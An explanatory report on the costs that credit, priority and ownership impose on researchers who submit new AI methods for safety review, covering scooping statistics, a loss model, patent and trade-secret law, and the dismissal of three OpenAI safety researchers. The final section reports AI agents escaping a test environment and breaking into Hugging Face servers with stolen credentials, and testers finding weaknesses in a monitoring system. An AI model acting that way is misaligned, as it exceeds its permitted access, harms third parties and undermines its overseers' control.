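# Credit, priority and ownership as obstacles to safety review of new AI methods

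## What a researcher risks by sending a new AI method for safety review

An AI method is a technique for building, training or running AI systems, such as a way of choosing training data or a procedure for rewarding a model's good answers. A model is the finished product, a file of numbers that a company can test, sell or switch off. In a safety review of a method, people outside the team that invented it examine whether it could cause serious harm, before wide use or publication.

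Outsiders who review AI today mostly look at companies and their products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The paper proposes letting auditors inspect training processes, but to check a company's safety claims rather than to judge a new technique. There is little direct evidence on whether AI researchers would submit their methods for review, or on what happens to those who do. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other sciences, economic theory or reviews of finished models, so conclusions about new methods have to be inferred from it.

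A safety review that waits for a finished product can come too late. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even when a model never reaches anyone outside the company. A method is also much harder to contain than a model. A company that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can take it offline. But once people have read a full description of a method, nobody can recall it, and any reader with the computers to run it can copy it at once. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on bargaining between inventors and investors, gives the example of Pythagoras, who could not have revealed his theorem and then told a listener who refused to pay to forget it.

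In an invented case, Ruth works at a small company that builds reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. She finds a training method that makes these models ten times cheaper to train. It also makes the written working harder to read, because the models drift into fragments and odd abbreviations. People who supervise reasoning models rely partly on that working to notice when a model is doing something it should not, so Ruth does not know whether anyone could supervise models trained this way. She would like somebody outside the company to review the method before it goes any further.

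The size of the saving is realistic. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They estimate that techniques common to the whole field cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others, which they interpret as evidence of proprietary know-how. At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. A method like Ruth's would therefore matter most to firms that want good small models cheaply, including her employer's closest competitors.

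### Credit, patents, secrets and Arrow's paradox

Much of a scientist's reward is recognition, which goes largely to whoever makes a discovery first. This recognition is called priority. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) restates the standard account, given by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1957: scientists earn credit at least in part by disclosing a finding before anyone else, and that credit leads to grants, promotion and prizes. Charles Darwin had not yet published *On the Origin of Species* when he received a manuscript from Alfred Wallace containing much the same idea, and he was distraught. A safety review delays publication, and a discovery earns no credit until it is disclosed.

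Companies can also protect an idea with a patent, an exclusive right to an invention that lasts up to about twenty years. To get one, the applicant has to disclose technical information about the invention to the public, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. This makes patents awkward for a dangerous method, because the patent office itself publishes it, usually eighteen months after filing, according to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets.

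A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while few people know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The formula for Coca-Cola is the usual example, and WIPO counts software algorithms too. Protection needs no registration and can last indefinitely, but it ends once the secret is public. It also gives no defence against a competitor who works out the same thing independently, and that competitor may even patent it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nonetheless describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and their source code, partly because copyright and patents protect them poorly.

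A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that limits how a person may share or use what someone shows them. A manufacturer that is thinking of licensing a secret process has to see it to judge what it is worth, so the owner first asks the manufacturer to sign an NDA.

A reviewer has to see a method before judging it, and this creates a deeper difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists call this the disclosure paradox. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes it as a standoff in which the investor will not pay for an idea he hasn't seen and the inventor will not reveal it until he is paid.

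Stephenson and colleagues model the paradox mathematically. An inventor has an idea worth ω with an investor's help and only α₀ω without it, where α₀ is at most 1. She shows the investor some portion of it, ω̂. An investor who pays a price P for that portion ends up with ω̂ − P, but one who takes it without paying ends up with ω̂, so the investor does better by taking it at any price above zero. The inventor foresees this, so she shows nothing and settles for α₀ω. If the idea is worth 100 with backing and 40 without, 60 is lost. The paper also cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which concluded that many investment relationships never form because the entrepreneur may fear imitation.

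Unlike a buyer, a safety reviewer with no laboratory, and no ties to one, has little use for a stolen training method. But Arrow's paradox still partly applies, because a reviewer cannot judge a method's danger without seeing it, just as an investor cannot judge its value. Arrow thought that buyers who cannot look at information may fall back on the average value of information of that kind. A reviewer with only a summary from Ruth would similarly have to judge her method's danger by the record of cost-saving techniques in general, most of which are presumably harmless.

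### What Ruth stands to lose

A researcher who sends a new AI method for safety review risks a rival publishing first or the reviewer blocking the work. Her employer could also lose its patent or trade secret, or punish her for showing the method to anyone.

A researcher is scooped when someone else publishes the same result first. Hill and Stein cite a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately to very concerned about it in their current work. The fear changes how people work. In Hill and Stein's data from structural biology, where scientists determine the shapes of proteins, projects with high scientific promise drew more competitors, finished more than two months sooner and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality than projects with low promise. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among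 publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition was the cause. In a survey experiment across several fields, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would run fewer quality checks. A safety review is another check, and researchers are most likely to skip checks on the most important discoveries.

AI has also shortened the time a rival needs to turn a shared idea into a result. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs, collected in September and October 2026. One respondent's group had shown work in progress to a visiting student, who later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent was "now afraid to share my ongoing work with people". These are individual replies,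 and Brandenberger et al. warn against treating the survey as rigorous data. Mathematicians can also lose a result to anyone who hears the question, whereas an AI method usually takes experiments to reproduce, which may give its inventor somewhat more time.

A rumour about a result can be enough to prompt a competitor to pursue it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's account of how its AI agents solved a famous problem about fluid flow. On September 1, its researchers heard that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Encouraged by this and by a jump in an internal model's performance, they set agents to work on all the open ones, and had a solution to Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started. The rumour traced back to Levent Alpöge, who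 works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had unpublished results on related equations. OpenAI recognises their priority on one of those results and denies having seen any of their work. Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool throughout the project, and asked whether the model had trained on them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company's later reply that his prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. But even by OpenAI's account, a rumour with no technical content helped to start the effort, so a researcher would be wise to hide even the fact that she has asked for a review.

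Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models how this kind of inference affects safety warnings. A laboratory with verified evidence of a danger loses k by publishing a warning and gains b because defenders act on it. But a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up. If the rival speeds up with probability x, and the laboratory loses K when it does, the laboratory warns only when k is less than b − Kx. K is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead, so the most advanced laboratories stay silent most often. This result is theoretical, without data, and it concerns public warnings about dangerous capabilities, not private requests to examine a method. However, a leaked request would reveal much the same information. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the chance that any one public warning causes a rival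 to speed up.

Some evidence suggests that researchers worry too much about being scooped. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a study of computing preprints (papers posted before peer review), treats the danger of being scooped through a preprint as a common myth and notes that researchers' perceptions of it may not match reality. This should only partly reassure Ruth, because a preprint publicly attaches her name and a date to the idea, while a confidential submission does not, unless she arranges some other record.

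The company could also lose its legal rights to the method. A public leak during the review could prevent it from getting a patent, because most countries require an invention to still be new when the applicant files. The leak would also end trade secret protection, which depends on the owner taking reasonable steps to keep the information secret. WIPO advises owners to have business partners sign confidentiality agreements whenever they disclose secret information, and a company that didn't do this might not meet the reasonable-steps requirement.

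An NDA protects less than it seems to. Stephenson and colleagues note that it works only after misuse, when the owner has to detect it, gather evidence, sue and show harm. That is especially hard with a training method. WIPO recommends secrecy for manufacturing processes more than for products, because competitors can take a product apart and learn from it. A model may likewise give little sign of how its developer trained it, which helps Ruth's company keep its method secret but would also help a thief hide the theft. Methods also spread when staff move between firms, which Arrow listed among the ways information gets out regardless of legal protection. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise argues that in AI, NDAs and trade secret law may stop specific disclosures but not keep researchers from taking their know-how to the next job.

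The reviewer might also object to publication. If the reviewer decides that cheap models with unreadable reasoning are too dangerous to spread, Ruth cannot publish without looking reckless, and her company may shelve the product. A competitor who never asked for a review could still release the same method a month later. The reviewer may also be wrong, and Ruth has few people to appeal to because the method is secret. It is hard to say how likely this is. In reviews of AI companies, the developer mostly has more power than the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. They recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. A small company has less leverage than the large developers they describe, and a single researcher has even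 less.

The greatest risk to Ruth personally may come from her employer. In many countries, according to WIPO, employees owe their employer confidentiality even without a written agreement, and the duty generally continues for a time after they leave. An employee who breaks a signed agreement might face penalties as well as damages. If Ruth shows the method to an outsider without permission, she may well be in breach, however good her reasons. Her interests may also conflict with the company's, because early publication would secure her priority but destroy the company's secret, and keeping the method secret would leave her without public credit.

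### What review offers in return

If the review found a serious fault, Ruth would learn of it before the method had her name on it, while she could still fix it. If the reviewer kept a dated record, the reviewer could also confirm what she knew and when. Her company might benefit too. Brundage and colleagues argue that independent checks let people invest in AI and deploy it with more confidence, because outsiders have good reason to distrust firms that check "their own homework". They are writing about whole companies and their systems, but a customer or investor who wonders whether a model with unreadable reasoning is safe would presumably also value an outside opinion more than Ruth's.

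Safety review can give the public time to prepare. If a reviewer confirmed that the method hides what a model is doing, other people could look for new ways to supervise such models before dozens of companies adopted it, or Ruth could hold back the harmful part. Ding's model gives some theoretical support for the view that voluntary disclosure does good on balance. In the model, when a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, warnings always reduce the expected risk of that accident, even though they sometimes spur a rival on. A laboratory that issues a warning despite the expense and the rival's pursuit must expect the defence to outweigh the added danger. Outside payments can break this guarantee, because a laboratory may then issue a warning for the money even when the race it starts does more harm than the defence does good.

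Most of these benefits go to people other than Ruth, including competitors, while she and her employer bear nearly all of the losses. A researcher who weighed only her own interests would therefore submit fewer methods than the public would like. The size of the shortfall depends on how large the losses are and how far careful arrangements can reduce them.

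## How much credit a delay or a leak costs

Two economists have measured what a scientist loses by finishing second in structural biology, a field with unusually good records of who finished when. The loss is smaller than scientists in the field expect. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI methods, so Ruth would have to adjust these figures.

### Races in the Protein Data Bank

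Scientists often abandon a project once a rival publishes, and an abandoned project leaves no paper to count. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, addressed this problem by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 molecular structures. Journals require structural biologists to upload a finished structure before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later, or releases it after a year if no paper appears. The economists could therefore see projects that teams had finished but never published.

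They counted a race whenever two teams uploaded structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before either structure became public. The team whose structure became public first won, and the other was scooped. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine uploaded its structure on March 27, 2013, and Leiden followed a week later. Irvine's structure came out in June, with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's in August, with a paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

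Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. Losers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winners, who published 88 percent of the time. Losers were also about 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and they received 21 percent fewer citations over five years. They still received about 44 percent of the two projects' combined citations, whereas in economists' models of scientific races the loser often gets nothing.

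If better teams won more often, the comparison would overstate the penalty for losing. Winners came from top-ranked universities slightly more often, and their track records predicted about 6 percent more citations whether or not they won. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little. Errors in identifying the winner probably make the estimated penalty of 21 percent somewhat too small. Hill and Stein's online appendix (2024) reports that the order in which structures became public matched the order of publication in only 83 percent of the 99 races where they could check both.

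The citation penalty for publishing second depends largely on the length of the delay. Hill and Stein found no difference in citations when the two structures came out within a month of each other, but a penalty of about 50 percent when they came out eight months apart. Teams with weaker projects may also have taken longer to publish, which would exaggerate the effect of the delay.

Most of the loss comes from journal editors' decisions. Among pairs where both teams published, the penalty was 16 percent, and it fell to 4 percent once the economists compared papers in the same journal. Of the scooped papers that got into journals like *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's work appeared. (Some less prestigious journals have explicit rules for accepting scooped papers.) A researcher who waits for a safety review to end before she submits her paper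 therefore risks being scooped before it is under review, when she has the most to lose. She would be better protected if the journal and safety reviews ran at the same time, provided she could still withdraw the paper if the safety reviewer found a danger.

Being scooped also affects later work. Over the next five years, scooped scientists received 20 percent fewer citations to their other papers. Those who had started publishing within the previous seven years received 34 percent fewer, and were 12 percent less likely to publish again in the life sciences during that time. After ten years, the effects were smaller and too imprecise to be sure of.

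Credit depends on reputation as well as priority. A well-known laboratory that scooped a little-known one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46 percent. If the same held for AI, Ruth's small company could expect less than half the credit in a race against a famous laboratory even if it published first, and about a third if it published second.

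### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. On average, the 822 who replied put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 percent, compared with 3 percent in the archive. They expected a scooped paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations than its rival, nearly three times the measured penalty. They also gave a scooped project a 67 percent chance of being published, whereas teams published 85 percent of such projects.

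Some of this gap arises because the economists asked about a better-than-average project and a rival that had published in *Science*. Among real projects of that kind, the chance of being scooped was 8 percent. Respondents may also have been thinking of looser overlaps than two teams solving the same protein. Only 9 percent of the people contacted replied, and they may have been the more worried ones. But these factors do little to explain the forecast of lost citations, because the real penalty among comparable projects was even lower, at about 14 percent. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025).

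Older surveys report higher rates of scooping, but over longer periods. In the 1974 survey, the two-thirds of scientists who had been scooped were counting their whole careers. At 3 percent per project, a scientist would have a two-thirds chance of being scooped at least once after about 36 projects, so the two figures are roughly consistent. Hill and Stein also cite a 2009 survey of experimental biologists by Hong and Walsh, which suggests that scooping is still common and that scientists still take the threat seriously.

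### Rushing

Scientists hurry even where they overestimate the danger of being scooped. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used facts known before anyone had solved a protein's structure to predict how many citations it would attract. The proteins with the highest predicted citations were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those with the lowest, and teams finished them more than two months sooner.

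The structures of important proteins might also be worse because those proteins are harder to solve, so publicly funded groups serve as a baseline. Their job was to map proteins systematically, and they published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while ordinary laboratories hurried. Measured against this baseline, competition shortened a promising project by more than four months and lowered the quality of its structure by 0.4 standard deviations.

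Their survey experiment produced an even larger difference in time. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that a rival was unlikely said they would need 17 months to finish a project, while those told that a rival was likely said 11 months. The second group's score for planned quality checks was only about 3 percent lower, though the drop was larger for repeating experiments or running new ones. More than 8,000 researchers answered the same questions, mostly with similar results, across structural biology and a range of other fields that did not include computer science.

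These scientists give up careful work to save two to six months. A safety review that took several weeks would use up a good part of that saving.

In biology, later teams made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to hurried work, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Later work cannot repair the hurried publication of a dangerous AI method in this way.

### The expected cost of a review

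Suppose that rivals finish the same work at a constant rate of r per month. The chance of being scooped during a review of t months is then 1 − exp(−rt). Economists have often modelled patent races this way. A constant rate means that time already spent does not bring a rival closer to finishing. That is unrealistic for any one team, but it's a reasonable approximation in a field where nobody can see how far the others have got.

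If r is 0.05, rivals have roughly a 5 percent chance of finishing in any given month. That is fairly pessimistic for structural biology, where the wait between upload and release is typically four months. Over that wait, the measured 3 percent chance of being scooped implies an r of just under 0.01, and the 8 percent chance for very promising projects implies about 0.02. The scientists' own guess of 27 percent implies about 0.08.

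At r = 0.05, Ruth has a 9.5 percent chance of being scooped during a two-month review and a 26 percent chance during a six-month review. Her expected loss is that chance multiplied by the citation penalty for being scooped. At the measured penalty of 21 percent, she would lose on average 2.0 percent of her citations from the two-month review and 5.4 percent from the six-month review. If the penalty were 59 percent, as scientists believe, she would lose 5.6 and 15.3 percent respectively.

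The review could also leak. Let q be the chance that it exposes the method to somebody who then publishes first, and let s be the share of credit that a scooped researcher loses. Ruth keeps her priority only if there is no such leak and no rival finishes independently, which has a probability of (1 − q) × exp(−rt). Her expected loss is therefore:

L = s × [1 − (1 − q) × exp(−rt)]

| Length of review | Loss at the measured penalty | Loss at the believed penalty | Measured penalty, with a 5% leak risk | Believed penalty, with a 5% leak risk |
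|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 2 months | 2.0% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| 6 months | 5.4% | 15.3% | 6.2% | 17.5% |

If r is 0.05, a 5 percent risk of a leak reduces the credit Ruth can expect by about as much as one extra month of delay. If r is 0.01, the same risk reduces it by as much as five extra months would. So a reviewer's speed should matter most to a researcher in a crowded field, and discretion to a researcher with few rivals.

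Ruth benefits from submitting her method for review when the expected benefit to her is larger than L. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the reviewer would catch a serious fault, and that she would lose half her credit if the fault came out after publication. The review is then worth 5 percent of her credit. With a 5 percent risk of a leak and the measured penalty, she should accept a review of up to about four months. If she believes the penalty is 59 percent, she should refuse anything longer than about three weeks. These inputs are invented and leave out any benefit to the public, but they show that a researcher could turn down a worthwhile review only because she overestimates how much credit she would lose.

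The calculation probably overstates how much credit Ruth would lose through a short review. If she publishes as soon as a two-month review ends, a rival who publishes during it is at most two months ahead, and a gap that small loses her little credit. If the penalty rises linearly from zero at one month to 50 percent at eight, the expected loss without a leak drops from 2.0 percent to about 0.2 percent for a two-month review, but only from 5.4 to about 4 percent for a six-month review. These figures assume that an editor would still take her paper, which is doubtful at the top journals if she had not submitted it before the rival published.

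### How far the figures apply to AI

The most direct evidence on AI researchers comes from *Everyone Else Does It*, for which Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI or on how people use computers. One recalled two very similar preprints that appeared two days apart. Another feared that if he waited a year or more for a conference to accept his paper, somebody else would publish the idea. Some post preprints partly to put a date on their work, and one called this "kind of like an insurance". The interviews show that some researchers fear being scooped, but they cannot show how often this happens to AI researchers or how much credit they lose when it does. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure either.

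Preprints probably make a safety review feel like a bigger sacrifice in AI than in structural biology. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. They are used to waiting months, and a review could happen during that time. An AI researcher who would otherwise post her paper this week gives up two months of public priority. On the other hand, preprints let the loser of a race publish within days of the winner, when the penalty for coming second should be small.

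Races may also be getting faster. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, one young mathematician reported losing a moderate result to a group that used AI. Another wrote that publishing partial results is no longer possible, because somebody may quickly solve the whole problem. A third thought it unsafe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. AI methods may be less exposed than theorems. But if AI tools raised r from 0.05 to 0.2, a two-week review would carry the same risk of being scooped as a two-month review did before, and a six-month review would carry a 70 percent risk.

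A method can also go out of date without anybody copying it. One interviewee in *Everyone Else Does It* said that after a few months a problem is often no longer interesting, or the best available technique has changed. The 21 percent penalty doesn't include this loss, because it comes from comparing two teams with the same result.

The penalty for publishing second should also be lower in AI. A protein has one right structure, so the second paper mostly confirms the first, and Hill and Stein suggest that this may make the penalty higher than in a field like economics. But there are many ways to make a model cheaper to train. If a rival published a different one, Ruth's method might still be worth publishing, particularly if the two could be combined.

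Much less is visible inside companies. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, draws on several accounts to say with confidence that leading AI companies keep some of their safety research to themselves. It is much less certain about why, and allows that the reasons may be harmless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding in its title. That finding fits the evidence of rushing among biologists, though an idealised race leaves out most of what a real company must consider.

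The largest difference may be money. According to Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, Meta reportedly offered one researcher, a start-up cofounder, a package worth $250 million over four years. Citations are a poor measure of stakes like these. But an offer that large presumably rewards a person's whole record and know-how, so it is weak evidence of what one delayed paper would cost.

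The method is valuable to Ruth's employer mainly because competitors don't have it. If a rival published it, the company could still use it but would lose most of its advantage, so s would be close to 1. In the example above, where the review was worth 5 percent, the 5 percent risk of a leak would cancel that benefit even if the review caused no delay. Ruth could reasonably want a two-month review that her employer would refuse given the same odds.

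## Who owns the method and who may show it

Ruth's employer almost certainly owns her method, so it can refuse a review. Before she shows the method to an outsider, she should check her employment contract and then the rights of any funder or co-author to establish who owns it. She should then find out whether the owner plans to patent it or keep it as a trade secret.

### Employers, funders and co-authors

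Technology companies usually have new staff sign an invention assignment, a clause that transfers to the company whatever they invent in their work. The UK's Patents Act gives an employer most inventions that employees make in the course of their normal duties, even without such a clause. In California, section 2870 of the Labor Code prevents these clauses from covering an invention that an employee developed entirely in her own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business. Ruth's company builds reasoning models, so it could claim a way of training them even if she had worked it out at home in her own time.

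A researcher can also sign rights away by accident. In *Stanford v. Roche*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011, Stanford researcher Mark Holodniy had promised to assign his inventions to the university. He then went to a biotechnology company, Cetus, to learn a laboratory technique, and signed a visitor's confidentiality form that used the words "do hereby assign" for inventions arising from the visit. A federal appeals court read Stanford's clause as a promise about the future and Cetus's as an immediate transfer. Roche, which had bought that part of Cetus's business, therefore became a co-owner of patents on an HIV test. Ruth should check any form a reviewer gives her for a clause that immediately transfers her rights.

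Holodniy's work had federal funding, and the Supreme Court held that this did not give Stanford the rights either. Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can generally keep the rights to inventions made with US government money, but they must report each invention to the funding agency and give the government a licence to use it. Private funders set their own conditions. Some require open publication, which prevents a researcher from keeping the method as a trade secret.

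Each joint owner of a US patent may use the invention without asking the others or sharing the income, unless they have agreed otherwise. Any co-author can also end a shared secret by publishing it. If Ruth developed the method with a friend at a university, she would need permission from the friend and probably from the university as well as from her own company.

### How disclosure affects a patent

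An inventor who publishes an invention in the United States has one year to apply for a patent. In Europe, anything available to the public before the filing date counts against the application, even if the inventor published it herself. If Ruth posted a preprint on March 1, 2027, before her company had filed, the company could still file in the United States until March 1, 2028, but it would lose its European rights at once. A company that wants patents in both places therefore has to file before it publishes. Europe makes an exception when somebody discloses an invention in clear abuse of the owner's trust, but the owner must file within six months of the disclosure.

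A company that has its method reviewed in confidence can normally still patent it or keep it as a trade secret. The European Patent Office does not count a person with a duty to keep the invention secret as a member of the public. But it treats information as public if even one person who was free to pass it on could have obtained and understood it. A single conversation with a reviewer who has no duty of secrecy could therefore deprive the company of a European patent.

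A sale can also start the one-year clock when the contract keeps the invention's details confidential, as the US Supreme Court held in *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019). In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a company that had sold a sweetener made by a secret process, and the company lost its patents on the process. Courts might well treat access to a model in the same way. Ruth's employer could then lose its chance of a US patent on her method by selling access to models trained with it for more than a year before applying, even though no customer knew how the company had trained them.

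Her company can avoid most of these problems by filing a patent application before the review. A US provisional application holds a filing date for twelve months, and the patent office doesn't publish it, but the application must describe the method fully enough to support the later patent. If the reviewer finds a danger, the company can let the application lapse and keep the method secret. (In rare cases, the government can order an applicant to keep an invention secret.) A training method may not qualify for a patent, because US courts reject claims to abstract ideas. But in 2025, a US Patent Office panel withdrew such an objection to a Google DeepMind application for training a model on new tasks while preserving its performance on old ones.

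### How disclosure affects a trade secret

An owner can show a trade secret to people who have agreed to protect it, but loses the property right by revealing it to people with no such duty, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides. The Court held that the company could expect confidentiality for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law explicitly promised it, but not for data submitted earlier or later without that promise. Likewise, a reviewer's promise on receiving a method would matter more than the reviewer's good intentions.

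An owner who shares a method under a nondisclosure agreement can lose legal protection for it by not following the agreement's terms. Convolve, a small technology company, showed Seagate its methods for quieter, faster disk drives under such an agreement. The agreement required Convolve to confirm in writing, within twenty days, that what it had said in meetings was confidential. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that Convolve had lost trade secret protection for information it failed to confirm.

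A careless disclosure can destroy both a trade secret and the chance of a patent. Suppose Ruth emails a full description to a safety researcher without a confidentiality agreement, and he posts it to a discussion group. The company loses the trade secret and probably the chance of a European patent, and it has a year to decide whether to apply for an American one.

### Reporting a danger without permission

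US law lets employees reveal a trade secret without the owner's permission in limited circumstances. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, protects a person from liability under federal and state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The person's sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The section also protects disclosure in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the person, and it doesn't cover confidential disclosure to an independent laboratory or a university expert.

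This immunity rarely covers a method that is dangerous but legal. Ruth suspects that a cheaper way of training models will make them harder to supervise, and no general US law forbids that. Current and former employees of leading AI companies raised the same problem in their 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat published. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

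Some newer laws protect employees who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It bars them from punishing staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. New York's general whistleblower law also covers substantial dangers to public health or safety if employees report them to a supervisor or a public body. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, proposed similar protection nationwide.

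European law is somewhat broader. The EU's trade secrets directive excuses a person who reveals a secret to expose "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in the public interest, and wrongdoing could include some legal conduct. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects people from retaliation only if they report a suspected breach of the law.

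Using a dangerous method can also violate SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If such a company promised to keep its models' reasoning readable and then used a method that made it unreadable, an employee could reasonably suspect a breach. Section 1833(b) would then protect a confidential report to the attorney general. Ruth's company is probably too small for this to help her.

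None of these laws clearly protects an employee who shows a legal method to an outside technical expert without permission. Government officials can receive her report, but they may be unable to judge it quickly.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information. The researchers faced a question much like Ruth's about what they could tell outsiders, although their case concerned the company's own models and an investigation of an incident, not a new method submitted for safety review.

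In July, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) says METR released a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, as Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The third fired researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

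From July 21 to August 11, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting the systems in use, but METR had not checked the fixes.

On September 1, *The Information* published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a design that reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. Ruth's method similarly makes models cheaper but harder to read. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source.

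According to the *Wall Street Journal*, security staff called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The newspaper also reported that some of the three had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. *Free Press Journal* says that OpenAI suspected the three of passing him details of its model designs. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on October 1.

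OpenAI accused the researchers of a "significant breach of trust". According to CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said in an October 9 statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), an internal memo praised the researchers' work and denied that the company had dismissed them for speaking out. OpenAI reportedly considered Signal an unapproved channel but did not give its use as the only reason for the dismissals.

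The three researchers replied on October 8 in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. They denied leaking to *The Information* or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak believed his close contact with evaluators complied with them. Balesni was working across companies to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he had support from board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing any material.

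Korbak and Wang also described separate explanations from the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

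OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled or the rules it says they broke, and it has not shown whether any design details reached Greenblatt. Its statement to *Fortune* did not link the dismissals to METR, although Korbak says OpenAI gave him that reason. As of October 11, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either account. Both sides may be partly right, because an employee can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still reveal too much or use a forbidden channel. Disappearing messages would make it harder for the researchers to show what they had said.

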